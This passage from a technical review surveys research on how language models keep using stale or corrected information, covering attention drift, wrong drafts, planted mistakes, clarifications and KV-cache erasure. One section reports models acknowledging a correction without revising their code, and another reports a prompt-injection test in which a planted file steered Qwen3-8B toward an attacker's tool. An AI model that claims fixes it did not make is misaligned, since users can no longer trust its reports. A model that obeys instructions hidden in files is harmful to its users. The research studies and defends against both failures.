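Attention is the operation that lets a model draw information from earlier tokens. It takes place in many small units called heads, each of which scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Guo and colleagues use the term attention drift for attention that favours old values over the current one. They measure it by the old values' share:

old share = attention to old values / (attention to old values + attention to the current value)

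In Qwen, after adjusting for length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and could be zero, so drift on this measure doesn't explain both models' errors.

A higher share could also accompany errors without causing them, so the researchers changed parts of the models directly. In Pythia-160M, a very small research model, they removed the heads that most promoted old values. This corrected 38% of the old-value errors, compared with 9% when they removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In Qwen, they replaced the old values' keys (the vectors that attention matches against) with keys from a similar prompt that the model had answered correctly. This closed about half of the gap in the model's preference for the current value over the old one. Attention to old values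 therefore contributes to the errors in these two models. Another way to test this is to block attention to an overridden statement altogether.

A simple calculation shows how old values can win together even if none of them wins alone. Suppose a model copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value has score s and the k old values have scores s₁ to sₖ, then

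p(current) = eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + … + eˢᵏ)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the current value gets four times as much attention as each old value. The model would then answer with the current value 80% of the time if there is one old value, 50% if there are four, and 6% if there are 64. This assumes that the scores stay the same as old values accumulate. A real model could give the current value a higher score in longer lists, or reason its way to the answer. GPT-5 must avoid this limit somehow, because it answered perfectly with 256 old values.

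### How much this matters in practice

Stale binding is unlikely when someone clearly corrects a single fact in a chat with a strong model. Strong models also seem able to handle decisions that depend on several changed values. Guo and colleagues gave four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 24 procurement and scheduling scenarios with revised requirements. The models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts that contained the full history. In the rest, the request failed, or the answer was in an unusable format or ran out of space, but the models never clearly chose the wrong option.

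Repeating the current value just before the question can help smaller models a lot. In the study's original dialogues, this raised accuracy from 5% to 98% for Mistral-7B, but only from 42% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. Redirecting attention inside the model worked better for Llama (89%) and less well for Mistral (81%). Both methods relied on a program to find the right value first, and redirecting attention also requires access to the model's internals. A reminder doesn't help if the software supplies the wrong value, which can happen when an agent's stored memory is out of date. *StaleBench* (2026) measures this problem.

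Long logs are still difficult even for frontier reasoning models. In CICM's hardest task, 16 parcels or software packages move among 16 slots, and each operation exchanges the contents of two to four slots. The log lists 2,048 operations, but some don't count because they were cancelled or took place in a test environment. The model must then say what is in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, gave 13 wrong answers and ran out of space on the other nine. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the researchers gave them the final contents of the slots.

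Guo and colleagues present these failures as further evidence that models use outdated information. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot. But the 16 items were moved so many times that nearly every item will have been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would do the same. The task also requires a long calculation, which a simple correction doesn't. In one case, Opus worked backwards through the log and correctly traced 210 moves before it misread one operation and followed the wrong slot from there. That looks more like a calculation error than a tendency to use old values.

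The distinction affects the remedy, because a model that makes slips needs a shorter calculation. In a small trial with four logs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered none of the questions correctly from the full history. It answered all four correctly when the researchers inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations, even though the whole earlier log remained in the context.

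## Does correcting a wrong assumption undo the work built on it?

A correction often fails to undo the work a model has already built on the mistake. Suppose the assistant in the server example assumed the logs were in UTC and relied on that to write an incident report and a script that flags late jobs. Once the user says the logs are in UTC+2, the assistant has to change the report's explanation and the script's logic as well as the time zone. Models usually accept a correction like this, but in experiments the earlier work still affected what they wrote next. The effect was large in many open-weight models and much smaller in the strongest models, which researchers have tested mainly on competition maths.

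### Solving a problem with a wrong draft in the context

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured how a failed solution in the context affects a model's next attempt at the same problem. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering maths, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. In the clean run, the model saw only the problem. In the other conditions, it also saw one or two wrong solutions, and the prompt told it to check each one step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution. The wrong solutions were plausible because they came from the three best open-weight models on each task. The researchers also kept only problems that these models solved on some attempts but not others.

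Wrong drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.88% to 17.50% with one wrong draft. GPT-5 went from 88.75% to 88.13%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75%. These percentages are less precise than they look because they come from ten problems with 16 answers each, so GPT-5's change is one answer out of 160. On two other competitions, with 13 and 21 problems, GPT-5 lost about six points.

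A second wrong draft often lowered accuracy further. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of the number puzzles with no draft, 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two. Correct drafts helped a lot, raising GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems to 73%, so a model that ignored every draft would lose that benefit.

These effects can build up when a model repeatedly revises its own answer. GPT-OSS-20B gradually became less accurate with each round of revision. When the researchers instead took a majority vote among independent attempts, its accuracy rose steadily as they added attempts.

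The instruction to check the draft accounts for much of GPT-OSS-20B's collapse. When Cheng and colleagues left it out, the model scored 41.25% on AIME 2024 with one wrong draft, a loss of about 11 points instead of 34. The 34-point loss therefore combines the effect of the draft with the effect of having to check and solve in one answer. The same instruction helped Nvidia's Nemotron-32B on graduate-level science questions, where the model scored 49% with it and 39% without.

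### What the new answer takes from the draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether models reuse a draft's reasoning. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other.

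If the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 × 6) ÷ (4 + 2), which equals 8. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign gives a correct answer, (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2), in one edit. Another correct answer, 8 + 4 + 6 × 2, is several edits away.

Models that had seen a wrong draft gave answers significantly closer to it than their clean-run answers were. This might have been because the prompt allowed them to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the gap remained when the researchers removed that permission. Staying close to the draft isn't itself a fault, as the example shows, because a nearly correct draft sometimes needs only one change. Beyond the accuracy figures, the test provides evidence that models follow a draft's structure even when they don't copy its answer.

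### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

A model may do badly because it mistakes a wrong draft for a correct one, or because it repeats the draft's errors even after rejecting it. Cheng and colleagues tried to separate these causes. In one condition, they told the model several times in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. They also reanalyzed the original experiment using only the answers in which the model had itself declared the draft incorrect.

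The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament:

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model found it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |
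| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 46.3 |

The label cut Nemotron-32B's loss from 15 points to 3, which suggests that the model had mostly been accepting wrong drafts as correct. GPT-OSS-120B, however, did worse with the label than without it, as it also did on the other three maths competitions.

On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models scored higher with a labelled draft than with no draft. The label may have helped by ruling out one of the options, since these questions are multiple-choice. But the science questions are also multiple-choice, and all six models scored below their clean runs on those, so this can't be the whole explanation.

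The last column makes the models look better than they are, because a model that finds the error in a draft probably understands the problem, and for some models the selection also dropped a few problems. Even with this advantage, GPT-OSS-20B answered only 33.9% correctly, compared with 57.2% on the same problems with no draft, so failing to notice mistakes doesn't fully explain its errors. Most of the other models recovered their clean-run accuracy on this competition, but on the science questions both Qwen models remained about 12 percentage points below it.

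### Cleaning the draft

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of having the model clean up a draft before using it. In the first, the model rewrote the draft to fix its mistakes, then solved the problem with the rewritten version in the context. In the second, the model wrote a general strategy from the problem alone, picked out the steps of the draft that were correct and fitted the strategy, and solved the problem with only those steps in the context.

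These are the percentages of correct answers on the science questions. The prompts for the final solution didn't ask the model to check the draft, so the "wrong draft" column also comes from a prompt without that request.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
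| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 45.3 |

Filtering worked much better here, probably because the model wrote its strategy before it saw the draft. A model that rewrites a draft has the mistakes in its context throughout. But the ranking changes with the task. On the 2025 tournament problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 62% with a rewritten draft and 46% with a filtered one. On a test of reasoning about code, Qwen3-32B stayed more than ten points below its clean run with either method.

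Both methods also at least double the computation, whereas restarting without the draft takes a single attempt. A filtered draft occasionally beat the clean run, as when Nemotron-32B reached 92% on the tournament problems, up from 80% with no draft. Some of that gain may come from planning a strategy first, which the clean run didn't include.

### Training a model to start again

The other remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to solve the problem from scratch whenever it found a mistake in a draft. The researchers built 80,000 training examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. For each wrong draft, they joined two pieces of the model's own reasoning, one that correctly identified the draft as wrong and one that solved the problem without the draft in the context. For each correct draft, the example showed the model confirming the draft and reusing its answer.

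When the context contained one wrong draft, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6% after training. The gains on the other three competitions were only 2 to 7 points, and on all four the model remained less accurate than it was without the wrong draft. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

The training had a high price when the draft was correct. Accuracy then fell by 22 to 28 points, for example from 73.1% to 50.6% on AIME 2024. Averaged over the four competitions, the model gained 9.4 points with a wrong draft and lost 25.0 with a correct one. If p is the share of drafts that are wrong, the training pays off only when

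9.4 · p > 25.0 · (1 − p)

which means that more than about 73% of the drafts would have to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and these numbers support no more than that.

### Mistakes that the model has already repeated

A mistake often appears several times in a conversation because the model keeps defending it or building on it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers either in the user's message, as a suggestion, or in the assistant's earlier turns. Nobody pointed out the errors, so the experiments measure the influence of an uncorrected mistake, not how much influence remains after a correction.

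That influence was strong even in well-known commercial models. On 43 questions about geometric shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared in the assistant's earlier turns. The study found similar drops in coding, although each model was tested there on 50 problems it had already failed once.

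Repeated mistakes lowered performance more than a single mistake did. In three small open-weight models, one earlier mistake lowered performance on multiple-choice tests by 10 to 42%, and five lowered it by 24 to 62%. With more mistakes, the models also chose the wrong answer that the researchers had planted more often. On a science test, 45% of Gemma-2-2B's wrong answers matched the planted one after two planted mistakes, and 94% did after five. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third would have matched. The planted answers were chosen at random, so the model wasn't just repeating mistakes it was already inclined to make.

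Even a correct earlier answer can narrow a model's choices. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct programs for five coding problems, presented as its own replies from the previous five turns. On three of the problems, it then wrote the same program in all 50 attempts, though it had written 3 to 27 different ones before. So after someone withdraws an assumption, the model may keep the old approach as well as the old facts.

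Nam and colleagues also trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes. Reinforcement learning with these conversations improved results by an average of 43% over the same training without them when the mistakes were the assistant's, and by 60% when they were the user's. The benefit was uneven, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing on average on logical reasoning tests. The trained models didn't reliably get better at fixing their own mistakes over several attempts. A model's own mistake may come from a problem it can't solve, whereas resisting a planted mistake only requires it to keep an ability it already has.

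### Clarifying a request after the model has understood it wrongly

A wrong assumption can come from an ambiguous request as well as from a false statement. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant might assume the review is a board meeting and write the memo for that. If the user then explains that it is an engineering post-mortem, the assistant may add the technical causes but keep the upbeat tone of a board paper.

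Researchers created 290 writing, planning and coding tasks in which the first request was ambiguous and a later message clarified it, then changed the order of the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%.

The order effect alone doesn't prove that the model was stuck on an early misreading. Lin and colleagues point out that it overlaps with recency bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the latest text, and with other effects of position. Recency bias should have helped when the clarification came last, so it can't easily explain the result, but some other sensitivity to order might.

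The study therefore also looked for contamination, meaning traces of the abandoned interpretation in the final answer. Let z⁻ be the abandoned interpretation and z⁺ the clarified one, and let φ(y, z) be how strongly an answer y supports an interpretation z. Lin and colleagues suggest the score

C(y) = max(0, φ(y, z⁻) − φ(y, z⁺))

An answer scores zero under this formula whenever it supports the new interpretation at least as strongly as the old one, even if it keeps much of the old one. They also allow a looser measure, in which an evaluator looks for traces of the old interpretation in the answer's wording, meaning or structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the evaluator in the experiments.

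Contamination was highest in coding:

| Task | Success | Average contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

A likely reason is that an assumption in a program affects many parts at once. If a script assumes that all times are in UTC, its data format, comparisons and tests may depend on that assumption, whereas an editor can often fix the tone of a memo line by line. But contamination can't explain most of the failures. Scores were low on average, and in the study's comparison of methods, only 1.2% of answers that used the plain conversation history scored 2 or higher. Even with the full information from the start, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed almost half the tasks.

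Another weakness is that one of the two tested models also graded the answers. It may miss traces that it would leave in its own work, and structural traces in code are hard for any judge to measure. Lin and colleagues call for human evaluation and tests on other model families.

Condensing the conversation did not solve the problem. Replacing the full history with a summary raised the models' success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also raised average contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. With a running record of the task's current state, contamination was higher still, at 0.295. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as if the user had settled it. Neither format marks which assumptions are only guesses, so the software can easily restate a guess as a fact when it condenses the text.

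### Acknowledging a correction without acting on it

An assistant can reply "you're right, the logs are in UTC+2" and leave its script unchanged. Lin and colleagues measured how often models acknowledged a clarification and how often they revised their work. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged it in 93.5% of cases and revised in 86.4%. On planning tasks, the rates were 96.4% and 93.3%. On writing tasks, they revised more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the clarification (84.0%), so they sometimes made the change without mentioning it.

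These averages don't show how many individual answers acknowledged the clarification without revising, but they do set limits. If A is the share of answers that acknowledged it and R the share that revised,

A − R ≤ share that acknowledged without revising ≤ 1 − R

This puts the share between 7.1% and 13.6% for coding, and between zero and 5.7% for writing. So an acknowledgement is usually honest, but in coding it's worth checking the work itself.

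A model can also fail to mention a mistake that it could recognise. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept wrong answers that the model could identify as wrong when asked about the facts separately, for example where Hillary Clinton was born. They then put each answer back in the assistant's turn and let the model continue. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, with the highest rate coming from Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two sets of questions.

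Yang and Jia could change how often models withdrew an answer by altering the model's hidden state at the end of the answer. When they shifted it in the direction associated with incorrect answers, the models withdrew over 70% of all answers, including correct ones. The shift therefore made the models more likely to withdraw an answer, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The study left out reasoning models, which often break off partway through a response to flag a mistake.

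### Telling the model to start again

Lin and colleagues also tested "explicit rollback", in which the user, after giving the clarification, tells the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% with an ordinary clarification to 27.5% with explicit rollback, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero.

A rollback is easier than ignoring race and gender, because the clarified request contains what the model needs for a new answer. This may explain why the result differs from Christian and Mazor's finding that instructions to ignore race and gender made matters worse. The rollback result is tentative, because it comes from one of the study's supplementary experiments, which together made up only 200 of its 7,160 trials.

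Another of these experiments tried to prevent the early mistake with a two-phase policy, in which the assistant asks about anything unclear that would change the answer before it starts the task. Models that answered directly committed to a wrong interpretation 40% of the time and had an average contamination score of 1.20. Listing their assumptions before answering reduced these figures to 27.3% and 0.82. Asking first eliminated wrong commitments but left some contamination (0.40), and the two-phase policy reduced both to zero. The policy may be good practice for ambiguous requests, but it wouldn't help with the server logs, because neither the user nor the assistant had any reason to doubt the time zone.

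### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

If wrong information moves a model more than right information does, the model is harder to correct than to mislead. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

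When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, 47.3 percentage points more than the baseline of 15.6%. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their mistakes, 18.8 points more than the baseline of 32.7%.

Part of this difference comes from the baseline, which already contained three votes for the right answer. Unanimous correct peers added three more, while unanimous wrong peers removed all three and put six votes behind a single wrong option. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, giving up 95.5% of its correct answers and fixing 98.2% of its wrong ones. By the study's measure, it still counts as far easier to mislead than to correct, because the mixed peers in the baseline had already corrected over half of its mistakes. The other three models did follow the group at different rates depending on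 whether it was right. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, gave up 79.6% of its correct answers and fixed 59.0% of its wrong ones.

Qu and colleagues offer two further explanations. The questions that a model first got wrong are probably harder, and the peers gave answers without reasons. A bare answer may make a model doubt itself without helping it solve the problem. A user's correction may work better if it includes a reason, such as "the server's settings page says UTC+2". Shah and colleagues' judges mostly stopped relying on a record after they received a specific reason to distrust it.

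### Do the strongest models still show the effect?

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much less affected by wrong drafts than the open-weight models, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition maths, because of the cost, and reported no results for them with drafts labelled wrong. The wrong drafts also came from weaker models, so their mistakes may have been easy to spot. A strong model might have more trouble with its own mistakes, since those are errors it is prone to. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have identical scores in all three conditions on one competition, which may be an error in the table.

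None of these five studies tests how well a frontier model repairs its own work after someone corrects the premise, which is what users of such models most need to know. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in any of the studies, was clearly susceptible to planted mistakes, but nobody had corrected those mistakes. The dialogues with clarifications used only Gemini 2.5 models, the experiments on peers used only small open-weight models, and the study of taking back answers looked at errors that no user had pointed out.

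A direct test would have a current model write the script for the server logs assuming the timestamps are in UTC, then tell the model that they are in UTC+2. Researchers would compare the revised script with one the same model wrote for UTC+2 from the start. They could run both scripts on log entries with known answers to check whether any part of the revised script still treated the timestamps as UTC. This check would not rely on another model's judgement.

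## Why does old information keep its influence inside the model?

Old information keeps its influence because a language model processes text in one direction. By the time a user corrects a statement, the model has already computed its internal representations of that statement and the text after it, and the correction doesn't change them. The next answer can draw on the old statement directly, or on later text that the model processed with the old statement in its context. Researchers have found both kinds of influence in open-weight models, whose internals they can inspect and change. It is much less certain that telling a model not to mention something makes that thing more prominent, as human psychology might suggest.

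### How a model stores what it has read

A model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). In every attention head of every layer, it computes three vectors from the token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point to get their attention weights. The output for token i is a weighted sum of the values:

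outputᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ, over all j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal, so a token's output can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model adds this output to the token's hidden state, and the next layer computes new queries, keys and values from the result. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, but from the second layer on they also contain information from the text before it.

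In the server example, the model computes the states for the assistant's words "90 minutes late" from context that includes "the logs are in UTC". When the user later types "UTC+2", the states for those new tokens depend on all the earlier text. But the states for the earlier "UTC" and "late" don't change, because each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

Old information would keep its influence even without the KV cache, which stores the keys and values for reuse. If the software discarded the cache and ran the same text again, the model would compute the same keys and values. But the cache makes the problem visible, because anyone who deletes a sentence must then work out which stored values are still valid.

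### What remains after deleting a sentence from the cache

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits a context into a prefix p, a span e to be erased, and a suffix s. The stored keys and values for p are still correct after e is deleted, because the model computed them before it reached e. The keys and values for s are no longer correct, because the model computed them all with e in the context. If software deletes only the entries for e, the model can't attend to the old statement directly, but the statement can still affect the answer through the entries for s.

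The exact remedy is to keep the cache for p and recompute all of s as if e had never been there. Each recomputed token must attend to the prefix and to the recomputed tokens before it, so for L tokens the number of query–key comparisons in each head is

|p| · L + L(L + 1) / 2

Suppose the prefix has 1,000 tokens, the old statement has 50, and 20,000 tokens follow it. Recomputing the suffix requires 20,000 new sets of states and about 220 million comparisons per head. Computing states for 50 tokens in the same place takes about 51,000 comparisons, some 4,300 times fewer. The length of the deleted statement barely affects the computation needed for exact removal. If only 100 tokens had followed the statement, recomputation would have taken about 105,000 comparisons, so removing a mistake early takes much less computation than removing it late.

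Recomputation changes the states of the suffix but not its words, so someone still has to delete the assistant's "90 minutes late" separately.

### Editing the cache instead of recomputing it

KVEraser is designed to get the effect of exact removal with less computation. It leaves the contaminated suffix unchanged and replaces the keys and values of the erased span with new ones, which a small trained add-on to the model generates from the prefix and the span. The new keys and values, which don't represent any text, are meant to offset the traces of the old statement in the suffix, so that the model answers as it would have without the statement.

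To train the add-on, Li and colleagues had the model answer from a clean context, then adjusted the add-on until the model was likely to give the same answer from the edited cache. If a₁ to a_N are the tokens of the clean answer and u is the user's question, the training minimises

−Σ log p(aₜ | edited cache, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The target is the clean run, so this trains the residual influence towards zero. The training used about 80,000 examples from Wikipedia and 11,500 from tasks like those in the tests.

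The researchers compared KVEraser with exact recomputation and four cheaper methods. One test hid two numbers for the same key in a long text, erased the first, and asked for the number. Another inserted a misleading passage into long documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a range where there were three sets of documents, and the time per question at the longest length:

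| Method | Numbers, 1K tokens | Numbers, 32K tokens | Documents | Seconds at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole suffix | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.6 |
| Drop the span's entries | 0 | 3 | 63–79 | 0.8 |
| Tell the model to ignore the span | 5 | 51 | 33–64 | 0.3 |
| Recompute 15% of the suffix, after the span | 22 | 29 | 79–91 | 1.5 |
| Recompute 15% of the suffix, at the end | 26 | 27 | 63–79 | 2.2 |
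| KVEraser | 100 | 100 | 90–94 | 0.3 |

Exact recomputation scores 100% on the documents because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the misleading passage. KVEraser scored close to that. With Qwen3-8B, the study's main model, KVEraser's running time rose by only 29.6% as length increased from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, while that of full recomputation rose 17.6-fold.

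Dropping the entries from the cache failed almost completely in the number test, apparently because it damaged the model's ability to read the rest of the cache. When Li and colleagues inspected Qwen's answers, the model had often given the right number together with others that were neither the right one nor the erased one. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the old number survived in the suffix.

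A test with malicious instructions provides better evidence. The researchers inserted a file that told Qwen3-8B to choose a particular wrong tool, then tried to remove the file's influence after the model had processed the whole context. When they dropped the file's cache entries, the model still chose the attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases. It could no longer attend to the file, so the states of the later text must have carried the file's influence. Instructing the model to disregard the file worked better here. The model then chose the attacker's tool in 38 cases, compared with 14 when the researchers used KVEraser.

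The results may overstate how often an instruction to ignore information fails. On the documents, Qwen failed 625 of 822 questions after being told to ignore the misleading passage, and it relied on the passage in 62% of those failures. But the researchers selected passages that had already misled Qwen, and their instruction quoted the passage in full, so the misleading text appeared in the context twice.

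KVEraser also has practical limits. Someone must first identify the span to remove, and the study covers only one continuous span in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a user of a commercial chatbot can't apply it. For a single correction, it's worth spending a few seconds on recomputation to get an exact result, so the time KVEraser saves matters mostly to companies that constantly edit long contexts. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) studies a compromise that needs no trained add-on. The user sets how much of the suffix to recompute, and the software chooses which parts.

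### States from before the correction

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether models use states they computed before a correction. The main experiment used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation and then rule it out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. The word "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause, but by then the model has already computed its states for "the deer".

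The abandoned reading affected how models read later text. After such a sentence, they were more likely to treat the noun in a new fragment, such as "the baby" in "While the nurse washed the baby", as the object of the verb. Averaged over 22 models, this effect was about three-quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was the object. Ding's comparison sentences controlled for the missing comma and the choice of verb.

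Ding then used activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's hidden states with states from a different run and observing what changes. Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with states from a version with a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. This removed about 63% of the effect across nine models and almost all of it in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact on average. The models therefore processed the later text using states from before the correction, even though newer states with the right interpretation were available.

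### How a corrected value reaches the answer

Ding's second experiment is closer to an ordinary correction. It used 200 short texts built from ten templates, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text then continued "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured the model's preference for the old value over the new one:

M = log P(Thursday) − log P(Monday)

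The presence of the word "Thursday" could by itself raise that word's probability, so the control text began with "The dinner is on Thursday" instead. The pull of the old value is M after the correction minus M in the control. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as one logit does in the loan experiments.

In eight of nine models, the old value had a pull of between 0.6 and 2.3 nats. Suppose Thursday and Monday are the only two options, and the odds of Thursday against Monday are 1 to 20 in the control, which gives Thursday a probability of about 5%. A pull of 0.6 nats would raise that to 8%, and a pull of 2.3 nats to 33%. Monday would remain the more likely answer in both cases. The pull only measures a shift towards the old value, so it doesn't show that the eight models "still prefer a value after it has been corrected", as Ding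 writes.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which moved 2.2 nats away from the old value. That resembles the overshoot in Christian and Mazor's loan decisions. Its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, had a normal pull of 1.35 nats toward the old value, so instruction training may be responsible. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had instruction training, and its pull was 1.79 nats. The other seven models were base models, and Ding presented the texts without the usual chat format, so the size of the pull in a chat assistant could be quite different.

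To find the route the old value took, Ding used attention knockout. This sets the attention between chosen tokens to zero in every layer and head, which shows whether the model needs that link. As a check, Ding first blocked the answer's attention to the correction, and the pull grew in all nine models. The table gives the percentage of the pull that remained after two other knockouts, for the eight models with a positive pull:

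| Model | Pull (nats) | Link from statement to answer blocked | Link from statement to later text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 110 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | 164 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | 134 | −6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | 208 | −3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | 112 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 16 | 113 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | −302 | 290 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | 48 | −20 |

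In the first five models, the old value reached the answer through the text in between, which includes the correction. Blocking the direct link from the original sentence to the answer did not reduce the old value's influence, while blocking the link from that sentence to later text removed most or all of it. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with the value reaching the answer directly from the original sentence. Llama-3.1-70B seems to have used both routes. The extreme percentages for Qwen2.5-32B partly reflect the old value's small initial influence, but they also suggest that the model used the direct route.

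Ding describes the second knockout as blocking "all later positions". The figures seem to make sense only if the answer still had direct access to the statement. Otherwise nothing after the first sentence could distinguish the meeting from the dinner, and the pull should have fallen to zero in every model.

Causal attention allows both routes, so a model's architecture doesn't determine which one it uses. Size doesn't either, since Qwen2.5-7B read the value directly and the similarly sized Qwen3-8B-Base did not. The difference presumably comes from training, but nobody has shown what in the training produces it. Because of this difference, deleting the old sentence's cache entries should remove most of its influence in a model like Qwen2.5-7B but very little in one like Qwen3-8B-Base. Li and colleagues found that a file's influence outlasted its cache entries in a tool test on Qwen3-8B, which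 is Qwen3-8B-Base after further training.

Marking a statement as wrong before the model reads it may not prevent the statement from influencing the model later. Ding tested whether this influence arises because the model stores the old statement as true before it learns otherwise. The test replaced the statement's states with ones the model had computed after the label "Mistake:". At least 72% of the influence remained in every model, contrary to Ding's prediction. For garden-path sentences, by contrast, changing the early states removed most of the effect.

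*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) also found a direct route from the context to the answer in a small model, for a fact that nobody had corrected. The context stated a dog's name, and blocking the answer's attention to the name in a late group of layers removed 59% of the benefit Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained from the context. The same experiment was impossible in Qwen3.5-2B because it contains blocks of a different design, Gated DeltaNet, which merge all past tokens into a single running state. These blocks have no separate entry for a sentence that software could drop or block.

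### Text that takes attention away from the question

An old statement may do harm even if the model gives its content no weight. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied sentences that are unrelated to the question and suggest no competing answer. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1. A slightly longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich, which lowered it by 2.6.

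Attention drift, in which a model attends too much to old values, can't explain the drop for "Berlin", because the irrelevant sentence about computers names no other capital. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the drop to a small set of attention heads. With the question alone, these heads attend to the question and to the marker at the start of the text. Adding the irrelevant sentence shifts some of their attention to it. The researchers split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant sentence and the part that came from everything else. The first part promoted words related to computers but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The drop came mainly from the second part, because the words of the question now contributed less.

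The weights in a head always add up to 1, so attention to one piece of text comes at the expense of another. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant sentence, blocking that attention removes P and divides the remaining weights by 0.7, which strengthens U by about 43%. In general, if a is the share of attention on the irrelevant text, the head's output changes by

−P + a / (1 − a) · U

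provided that the head's inputs stay the same.

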